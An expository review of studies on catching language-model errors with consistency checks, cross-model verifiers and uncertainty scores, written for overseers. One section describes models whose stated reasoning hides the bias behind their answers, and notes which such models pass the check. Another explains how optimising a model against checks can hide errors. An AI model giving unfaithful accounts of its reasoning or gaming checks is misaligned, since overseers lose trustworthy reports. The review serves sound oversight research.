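In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues divide wrong answers by whether any rewording of the question corrects them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then asked each one again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings.

If the model answers at least one paraphrase of the question correctly, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to say two, although they know that it was Noah's ark. If the model answers every paraphrase incorrectly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. *Uncorrected error*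 is a less confusing name. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were uncorrected errors, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed doubt at least once.

For the median "correctable" question, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four). The right answer would therefore seldom win a majority vote over the wordings, so these errors are harder to repair than the word "correctable" suggests.

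A check that looks only for disagreement can catch a wrong answer if just one rewording produces a different answer. Suppose a model usually gets a question wrong, and each rewording independently has a 15% chance of producing the right answer. Four rewordings then include at least one right answer 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴), and ten do so 80% of the time. The two to four rewordings that *SAC3* recommends would often be too few to catch such errors, unless the wrong answers also conflict with each other.

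The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the idea that a correctable error shows the model had the knowledge all along. A model that guesses right 5% of the time has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 attempts. However, Kim and colleagues report that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, and that the paraphrases do not, on average, make the right answer more likely by giving hints. They also point out that extra versions can only move an error from uncorrected to correctable, so the uncorrected share is an upper limit.

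That 36% counts errors that stayed wrong under rewording, even if the wrong answer changed, so it also isn't the share of errors a paraphrase check would miss. If a model dates the town library's opening to 1921 under one wording and 1934 under another, and both dates are wrong, the error is uncorrected, but the overseer still sees a conflict.

When some of the prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, uncorrected errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, and errors with expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. So for most of the errors that no rewording fixed, the model expressed doubt under at least one version of the prompt. This check is easy to run and looks promising, but the percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the same instruction leads a model to express doubt about a right one. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average,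 half of the remaining uncorrected errors, compared with 36% of the correctable ones, although the detectors varied widely.

### Rules that true answers must obey

Fluri and colleagues use broader rules to check answers that nobody can mark, and chess is the clearest case. The best engines play far better than any human, so no human can say whether an engine is right to value a position at 0.3. But under the rules of chess, a position without pawns or castling rights has exactly the same value after the board is rotated, and a beginner can recognize the rotation. If the engine values the two boards at 0.3 and −0.4, at least one value is wrong.

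Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They took most of their test positions from games between masters, but generated positions without pawns at random because these are rare in such games.

| Change that should not affect the value | Positions | Values differ by over 0.1 | By over 0.5 |
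|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning a position from a master game and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. The high rate in the first row is probably due in part to the random positions, which look unlike those in human games, and to the scoring, which used the largest difference over several rotations and reflections.

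Eight times as much search made failures on recommended moves only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the boards that have produced the largest discrepancies so far. It found many failures that random sampling missed. At a setting where 0.05% of random boards gave a difference above 0.5, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the evolved boards did. An overseer of a very capable system therefore has reason not to read much into a clean result on random questions.

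Chess engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. The engine Stockfish can value positions with a neural network or with a formula written by chess experts. Fluri and colleagues gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took about fifty times as much search for the formula as for the network. Playing the recommended move then changed the value by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of positions for the network and 0.2% for the formula. With the same amount of search as the network, the formula's rate rose to 1.2%, so the extra search probably explains its better result.

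### Broken rules in forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 against four rules. They asked every question at least three times and used the median answer to reduce the effect of random variation. The last two columns show the share of tests in which the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
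|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, the 100-metre record cannot get slower over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

To see how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, the researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identical question four times instead of wording it four ways. Strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%, so most of the inconsistency came from the wording. In many of its worst failures on negation, the model overlooked the word "not", or worked out the right forecast and then reported the chance of the opposite event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem.

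Because GPT-4 improved so little on Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex rules may go on exposing mistakes as models get better. They may be right, but the high rate in the last row is partly a product of the scale. For Bayes' rule, the violation is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 gives a violation of 0.2. For negation, the sum of the two forecasts has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to give the same violation. There were also only 51 Bayes tests, so the drop from 68.6% to 58.8% could be due to chance.

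The bail experiment tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the records of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A chess position has a true value, but people may disagree about whether there is a correct bail decision at all. The argument therefore needs an extra premise here, but only that a worse record should never help the suspect. Most people would accept this whatever they think of the individual case.

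In another legal experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a small classifier that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a random fact of the case, the verdict changed only if the model had been close to undecided. When they paraphrased the fact the model attended to most, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. An overseer with access to a model's internals can therefore find inconsistencies that tests from outside would almost always miss.

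### Pricing an inconsistency

No forecaster is perfectly consistent, so an overseer needs to know which violations are serious and how to compare, say, a violation of the negation rule with a violation of Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures violations of all the rules on one scale by calculating the risk-free profit a trader could make from each inconsistency.

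They treat the forecasts as prices in a market with a logarithmic payment rule. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, a total of 110%. The trader moves the first price to some value p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The profit is then

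- ln(p/0.6) + ln(p/0.5) if the event happens;
- ln[(1 − p)/0.4] + ln[(1 − p)/0.5] if it doesn't.

A higher p raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. This requires p²/0.30 = (1 − p)²/0.20, which gives p ≈ 0.5505 and a profit of about 0.010 either way. In general, for a forecast a of the event and b of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

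V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, V = −2 ln(0.5477 + 0.4472) ≈ 0.0102. Paleka and colleagues count any V of 0.01 or more as a failed check, a threshold they chose to match this case.

The measure is larger for errors near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, also ten points short of 1, but V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. That seems reasonable, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts that chance at only 1%.

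By this standard, even o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, was very inconsistent. It failed the negation check on 58% of tests built from prediction-market questions and 52% of those built from news articles. It failed the paraphrase check on 56% and 53%, respectively.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether violations predict accuracy, using questions that had been settled since the models' training data ended. Their forecasters included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The table gives the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive figure means the less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

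| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| *Errors on MMLU, a general test* | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Violations of the rules about conditional probability predicted forecasting accuracy well on both sets of questions. Violations of the two simplest rules did not, and on the news questions the forecasters with smaller negation violations tended to be less accurate. In the last row, a model's error rate on an ordinary multiple-choice exam predicted its forecasting nearly as well as the ten rules combined. (A second measure of violation, based on how many standard deviations the forecasts lie from a coherent set, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.) Much of the correlation may therefore exist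 simply because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting, as Paleka and colleagues accept in part. They also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than answering 50% every time.

These correlations are between forecasters, not between individual forecasts. They suggest that an overseer choosing between two models for questions about 2035 could learn something from how consistent each model is. They don't show that a particular forecast is more likely to be wrong if it breaks a consistency rule.

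### Contradictory answers and the reasoning behind them

Reversing a comparison can test a model's stated reasons as well as its answers. Suppose a model says that book A is longer than book B, then says in a separate conversation that B is longer than A, and gives a plausible argument each time. One answer is wrong, yet the model argued for it convincingly, which suggests that the argument did not determine the answer.

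*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applied this idea to 4,834 pairs of questions, where the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Since a contradiction might be an ordinary mistake, the experimenters counted a pair only if the model favoured one answer by at least five percentage points across a group of similar questions, and its wrong answer in the pair matched that bias. If a model answers yes too often when comparing books by length, and this tendency is missing from its reasoning, the reasoning probably omits something that influenced the answer.

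The two most consistent models rarely contradicted themselves in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 2 pairs (0.04%) when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 7 (0.14%). These low rates suggest that this specific fault is rare in both models, but the check detects an unstated influence only if that influence makes the model contradict itself. A model that always favoured books by a certain author, and invented other reasons for its choices, would give compatible answers to both questions and pass.

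### Rewordings that change the meaning

Even paraphrases that people have checked by hand can differ in meaning and cause false alarms, as "by 2035" and "before 2035" might. The appendix to Fluri and colleagues' paper includes a set of paraphrases about whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 "deaths" before 2050, but one version has "casualties" instead of "deaths". Casualties often include the wounded, so a careful forecaster should give that version a higher probability.

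*SAC3* relies on a language model to confirm that its rewordings are equivalent, but a model that misunderstands a question may also misjudge which other questions mean the same thing. Ganesh and colleagues generated paraphrases automatically and did not verify them.

The alternative is to use only rules that hold without exception, like the rotation of a chessboard. Every violation of such a rule is a real mistake, but these rules miss more mistakes and are hard to find outside games and probability. Fluri and colleagues expect that overseers of stronger models will have to accept looser rules and have a person or a trusted model review each apparent violation.

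Even an exact rule can give misleading results when a forecast influences the event. Suppose a city will close a bridge if a model predicts a likely collapse. A forecast of 80% leads to closure and repairs, which make a collapse unlikely and the forecast wrong. In other situations, either of two different forecasts can make itself true. For example, customers may withdraw their money and cause a bank to fail if the forecast is failure, but leave it there if the forecast is survival. Two copies of a model could then disagree without either being mistaken. Fluri and colleagues say that their checks do not yet account for such effects.

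### Consistency without accuracy

Answering 50% every time passes several of these checks, but Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks is difficult without a consistent picture of the world. This is plausible and a good reason to use many rules.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model might wrongly assign a probability of 100% to the Cavendish banana losing its market share, and give related forecasts that all fit that error. Its conditional probabilities would multiply correctly, and no trader could make a risk-free profit by betting against its forecasts. Consistency checks are therefore much better at ruling out systems that make haphazard errors than systems that have learned a falsehood thoroughly.

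### Training a model to be consistent

When a model fails a check, the natural response is to correct it until it passes, but this may remove the warning and leave the error. Suppose the model learns to translate every question into one standard wording before answering. It will then wrongly date the library's opening to 1921 however the overseer asks, whereas previously one wording might have produced 1912.

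Two experiments suggest that this concern is realistic. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and make the two probabilities add up to 1. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Both increases are small relative to the number of tests, so the safest reading is that the improvement did not extend to the other two rules.

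Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects itself. It takes a question, generates related ones, collects GPT-4o-mini's forecast for each, and replaces them with the consistent set that the risk-free trader would choose. Repeating the process up to four times made the forecasts steadily more consistent on the rules it used. The forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules.

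That result limits what we can conclude from the earlier correlations. Even if consistency is a fair guide to accuracy in models that nobody has optimised for it, it may become a poor one once someone does. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second system generate new checks that the model is likely to fail, so that the model can't be optimised for a fixed list. A simpler precaution is to keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing, though this works only as long as nobody adjusts the model in response to the results.

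## Experiments that compare one model with another

Resampling a model can't reveal an error that it makes every time, but a second model from another company, trained on partly different data, may not make that error.

In one example from *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine answers named Elkie Brooks and one correctly named Chris Rea. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which they treat as the weaker model, named Rea all ten times.

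A small classifier estimates how strongly each answer implies each other answer, from 0 to 1, and the disagreement score is 1 minus the average estimate. Llama's ten answers split nine to one, so about 82% of pairs matched (0.9² + 0.1²) and the disagreement among them was only 0.18. The disagreement between Llama and Mixtral was 0.92.

A better formula for scoring Llama's own answers probably wouldn't have helped much. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled examples to predict whether the model's main answer was wrong, using the pairwise scores among ten answers. On trivia and general-knowledge questions, the best existing formulas did almost as well as this network. The network did clearly better when it also had the scores between two models' answers, even when the verifier was weaker than the model it checked. Its performance without those scores is only an estimate of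 the best that resampling alone can do, because another network might do better.

### Calling the verifier only for doubtful answers

Ten answers from a verifier with 70 billion parameters cost about ten times as much as ten from a model with 7 billion. Xue and colleagues therefore use the verifier selectively:

1. Draw ten answers from the first model at temperature 1 and measure how much they disagree with each other.
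2. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, accept the model's answer. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer as probably wrong.
3. If it is in between, draw ten answers from the verifier, and flag the first model's answer if the two models disagree by more than a third threshold.

They set the thresholds on 400 questions with marked answers, and the thresholds still worked well on different questions from the same collection. Five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters took turns as the first model and the verifier, which makes 20 pairs. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the average results were:

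| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The rule therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier's compute while keeping 95% of the benefit. Checking 72% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with a 70-billion-parameter verifier still adds about seven times as much compute as resampling the small model. An overseer who accepts 70% of the benefit can skip more than half of the verifier calls.

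Mixtral was the most efficient verifier on a small budget because it uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token. When the verifier was weaker than the model it checked, sending the verifier more questions first improved detection and then worsened it. A weak verifier helps settle doubtful cases but contradicts many correct answers.

### Uncertainty within and between models

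Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, separate what resampling reveals from what other models add. They define three quantities from the similarity s between two answers:

- within-model uncertainty = 1 − the average s over pairs of the model's own answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average s between its answers and those of the other models;
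- between-model uncertainty = total − within-model.

They call the within-model part aleatoric and the between-model part epistemic. "Within-model" and "between-model" are clearer names, since a single model's answers often vary because it lacks knowledge, and statisticians would call that kind of uncertainty epistemic.

Suppose two models each give four answers about the town library, which opened in 1912, and let s be 1 if two answers give the same year and 0 if they don't. (The real experiments measure similarity of meaning by degrees.)

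| First model | Second model | Within | Total | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 four times | 1912 four times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1921 four times | 1912 four times | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1912 twice, 1921 twice | 1912 four times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1921 four times | 1921 four times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the first model's answers form 16 ordered pairs, counting each answer paired with itself. Eight of them match, so the within-model uncertainty is 0.5. Eight of the 16 pairs across the two models also match, so the total is 0.5 too. The between-model part is the total minus the disagreement found by resampling the first model, so it is zero here even though the two models answer differently. It can also be negative. In the fourth row, both models make the same error, and none of the three quantities can distinguish this from the correct agreement in the first row.

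The within-model part cancels out in the sum, so total uncertainty equals the disagreement between models. This is nearly the same score that Xue and colleagues use in their final step.

### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They compared ten answers from a single model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used ten samples. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models. Each task had only 100 prompts, so the last column also gives the number of wrong answers per model.

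| Task | Within-model | Total | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a text) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 52–88 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 40–63 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
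| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 38–58 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 55–70 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

Total uncertainty had the higher average on all ten tasks. Two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and translation, depend on as few as three wrong answers per model, so the gain on HotpotQA is better evidence. On TruthfulQA, both scores were only slightly better than guessing.

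Drawing more samples from one model did not make up the difference. In a separate test on TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.74 with five samples to 0.77 with twenty, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. Two answers from each model gave 0.87 in that test and 0.82 in the main results, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

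Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures for Claude are low, so comparing its answers with those of other models did not make its errors easy to find.

An overseer could use these scores to decide which answers to withhold. On HotpotQA the models were right about 63% of the time. If the system withholds the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest is 66.2% with within-model uncertainty and 69.2% with total uncertainty. A score that ranked every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one would raise it to about 79%. When the system withheld 20% of answers, total uncertainty gave higher accuracy than within-model uncertainty on eight of the ten tasks. When it withheld 10%, total uncertainty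 was better on only four and tied on two. Averaged over all shares of withheld answers, total uncertainty had the lower error rate on every task.

Getting ten answers from five models takes a similar amount of computation to getting ten from one, but five models are less convenient to run. On one graphics processor, ten answers from a single model took 244 seconds, and two from each of five models took 392 seconds, mostly because the software had to load each model in turn. With five processors, the five models took about 78 seconds.

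### Right answers that other models contradict

Between-model uncertainty worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues measured this overlap for each task and found a correlation of 0.72 with the AUROC of between-model uncertainty. They also measured how much the models' strengths differed, using the rise in accuracy if someone always picked whichever model was right. Between-model uncertainty worked worse on tasks where this rise was larger, with a correlation of −0.72.

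Comparing a model with others can make warning scores less reliable if the model is more accurate than they are, because it gets a high score when it is right and they are wrong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five models, answering 69% of questions correctly, against 35% to 61% for the others. Its within-model uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.73, but adding the comparison with other models lowered this to 0.63. Overseers of an unusually capable model should expect some of this effect.

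Tasks with many good answers cause a similar problem. Two accurate summaries of an article may emphasise different points, which the software counts as disagreement. The correlations are rough because they come from about ten tasks, but they suggest that comparing models works best when a question has one right answer and many wrong ones.

### Whether to check the most consistent answers

The two studies differ on when to call the verifier. Xue and colleagues accept an answer without calling the verifier when the first model's samples nearly all agree, but those samples would also agree if the model were repeating an error.

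Hamidieh and colleagues sorted answers into thirds by within-model uncertainty. In the most consistent third, wrong answers had higher between-model uncertainty than right ones, and the difference shrank as within-model uncertainty rose. Among the most consistent 5% of answers, wrong ones also had significantly higher between-model uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that accepting consistent answers misses a critical kind of failure.

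Part of this pattern follows from how the quantities are defined. Total uncertainty is at most 1 when similarity runs from 0 to 1, so the between-model part can't exceed 1 minus the within-model part. If a model's own answers disagree by 0.7, the between-model part is at most 0.3, whether the answer is right or wrong. The comparison therefore shows that a second model adds less to resampling when the first model's answers vary, but not that the second model's answers are uninformative in those cases.

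The two studies also have different aims. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and resampling sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 600 | 30 |
| Mixed | 300 | 120 |
| Scattered | 100 | 80 |

An overseer with 300 verifier calls will find the most errors by using them on the mixed group, which contains 120 errors. Using the same calls on randomly chosen consistent answers would reach only about 15. But if the overseer always uses them on the mixed group, the verifier never checks the 30 errors among the consistent answers, and resampling can't find them either.

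The evidence for a middle range is also weaker than it looks. Xue and colleagues used the marked questions to set the thresholds, and their algorithm allows the lower threshold to be zero, in which case the verifier would check the most consistent answers too. Their results show how many questions the verifier must check, but not which ones were most worth sending to it.

If an overseer is worried about a mistake or an unwanted aim that shows up every time, the sensible compromise is to drop the lower threshold and keep the upper one. Scattered answers are still flagged, and the verifier checks all the others. This takes 900 verifier calls in the example, so it is practical only if each call is cheap.

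### Scoring a finished answer in one pass

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reduces the computation by not having the verifier write anything. The verifier receives the question followed by the first model's answer and, in a single pass, computes the probability it assigns to every possible token at each position in that answer. Writing its own answer would take one pass per token.

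*Cross-model perplexity* measures how unlikely the verifier finds the answer:

CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ)]

Here yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and pₜ(yₜ) is the probability the verifier assigns to it given the question and the earlier tokens. If the tokens of a two-token answer have probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10.

*Cross-model entropy* measures how undecided the verifier is at each position, averaged over the answer:

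CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) ln pₜ(w)

The inner sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose the first model dates the library to 1921, and treat a year as one token:

| Verifier's probabilities | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for 1912, 5% for 1921 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 20% for each of five years, including 1921 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 95% for 1921, 5% for 1912 | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Perplexity is highest when the verifier strongly favours another answer. Entropy is the same in the first and last rows because it ignores which token the first model wrote. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy depends only on the question and the verifier, so it is more a measure of how hard the question is than of disagreement between the models.

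Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per task. The verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. As a comparison, they computed the entropy and perplexity of the first model on its own answer. The mean AUROCs were:

| Task | Own entropy | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
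| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with a passage to read | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity succeeded most clearly on MMLU, where it beat the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. In one pair, with Llama-3-8B checking OLMo-7B, cross-model perplexity was on average nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the other cases, while OLMo's own entropy was about the same in all of them.

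On trivia questions without a passage, the first model's own entropy was the best of the four scores. With a passage, it beat cross-model perplexity by a wide margin and nearly matched cross-model entropy.

The worst failure came when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models, which were almost equally accurate, shared weaknesses. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30, and Qwen's entropy still reached 0.77. This suggests that something about the wording of Mistral's answers distorted both perplexity scores. As Gorbett and Jana acknowledge, perplexity can penalise a correct answer because the verifier would have phrased it differently.

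### More accurate but more expensive comparisons

Gorbett and Jana also had the verifier write its own answer and checked whether it matched the first model's. The next table leaves out pairs whose accuracy differed by five percentage points or less, so its perplexity figures differ slightly from those above.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
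| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Ask the verifier whether the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Compare with the verifier's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy (ten samples from the first model) | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing answers worked better than either single-pass score on every task, and its advantage was by far the largest on mathematics. With Qwen-7B as the verifier, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Qwen-7B solved 90% of the maths problems, so comparing answers with its own was nearly the same as checking them against an answer key.

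Single-pass scores probably do badly on mathematics because the verifier's input includes the first model's reasoning when it scores the final answer. If that reasoning contains an early mistake, the wrong answer follows naturally from it and may not look unlikely. Consistent with this explanation, scoring only the final number gave a mean AUROC of 0.62 over eight pairs, compared with 0.66 for scoring the whole text, even though the final number determines whether the answer is right. A verifier that solves the problem itself avoids the mistake unless it makes the same one.

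A maths answer can run to 256 tokens, so having the verifier write one takes much more computation than computing perplexity in a single pass. On multiple-choice questions, the verifier needs to write only one letter, so comparing answers takes about as much computation as computing perplexity. It also works about as well on these questions.

Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct worked about as well as guessing on three of the four tasks. The probabilities these small models give to an answer are apparently more informative than their stated verdict on it. This result may not hold for current models, which are much more capable.

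### Choosing a verifier

A verifier needs to have knowledge the first model lacks, or at least to make different mistakes. The studies' results differ on which matters more.

Gorbett and Jana emphasise the value of a verifier that makes different mistakes from the model it checks. On MMLU, they found almost no correlation (0.12) between the AUROC of cross-model perplexity and the difference in accuracy between the two models. The best pair was OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, two models of the same size from different developers. On trivia, a more accurate verifier helped, with a correlation of 0.63. They conclude that for multiple-choice knowledge questions, it is enough for the verifier to have a different architecture and training.

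Their results for individual pairs give less support to this conclusion. They checked two small models, Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B, with both Qwen-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all seven available comparisons across the four tasks, the verifier from the small model's own family had the higher AUROC for cross-model perplexity, though once by only 0.001. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B was a better verifier for Llama-1B than Qwen-7B was (0.82 compared with 0.79), even though Qwen-7B was ten points more accurate. In each of these pairs, the verifier was at least six times the size of the model it checked, so it may have known so much more that sharing a family didn't matter. The experiments included no pairs of the same size from the same family, which would be needed to isolate the value of different training.

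Hamidieh and colleagues provide better evidence that different training helps. They replaced the other models with copies of the first model whose weights they had altered with random noise, and the gain was smaller overall than with models from other developers. But noisy copies are more alike than two separately trained models from one company, so this result doesn't settle whether an overseer should avoid verifiers from the same family as the model being checked. In Tan and colleagues' tests on repeated errors, using a verifier from a different family helped slightly, and using a larger verifier helped more.

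More capable verifiers also helped in other experiments. Xue and colleagues got their best results with the strongest verifier when the budget was large. Hamidieh and colleagues checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions with one other model at a time. Larger verifiers gave larger gains, but even one less than half the size of Mistral-7B worked better than resampling.

An overseer of the most capable model available has to use a weaker verifier. Hamidieh and colleagues tested weaker verifiers on TriviaQA, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to check models with up to 32 billion. Both resampling and comparison tended to get worse at finding errors as the size of the checked model increased, but comparison still worked better than resampling. This is encouraging, but it comes from one set of questions about facts that a smaller model may well know. Gorbett and Jana did not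 test weaker verifiers and expect their method to do worse with them.

On balance, a verifier from a different developer with similar or greater ability is a good default. Ability seems to matter more when the questions require knowledge or calculation that the first model may lack. If the two models often make the same mistakes, neither a different developer nor a larger size will help, so how often their errors overlap needs to be measured directly.

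### When the models disagree

Disagreement doesn't reveal which model is wrong. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time and the verifier 70%, their errors are independent, and they always give different answers when both are wrong. They then disagree on 44% of questions:

| Case | Share of all questions | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model is right | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 55% |
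| Only the verifier is right | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 32% |
| Both are wrong | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 14% |

A disagreement raises the chance that the first model is wrong from 20% to 45%, which makes it worth investigating. But the first model is still right more often than the verifier when the two disagree, so switching to the verifier's answer would make the results worse.

Switching to the verifier can make sense if it is known to be the better model. Gorbett and Jana tested a system that passes a question to the verifier when cross-model perplexity is high. Their score measures how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the system recovers, averaged over every possible number of questions passed on. Passing on questions at random would score 0.5 by their formula. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 on MMLU and 0.63 on mathematics, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for the first model's own entropy.

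When neither model is clearly better, the overseer needs outside evidence. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, a system that searches the web when answers conflict. In one version, ChatGPT and a verifier model, Qwen-Max, answer six rewordings of a question. If too many of their answers differ, ChatGPT revises its original answer using the search results. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 61.4% to 72.4% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

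That gain comes from both the warning and the search. A fairer test of the warning is to trigger the same kind of search with different checks. With the *SAC3* method as the trigger, accuracy was 67.0% and the system searched for 24.5% of questions. The full version of Rowen reached 75.6% and searched for 20%. But the full version also compares ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese, and in this experiment that comparison alone reached 74.0%, slightly better than the second model alone.

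## Measurements of the errors that models share

A second model can only expose an error that it doesn't also make. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to make critical programs safer through *N-version programming*. In this method, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million.

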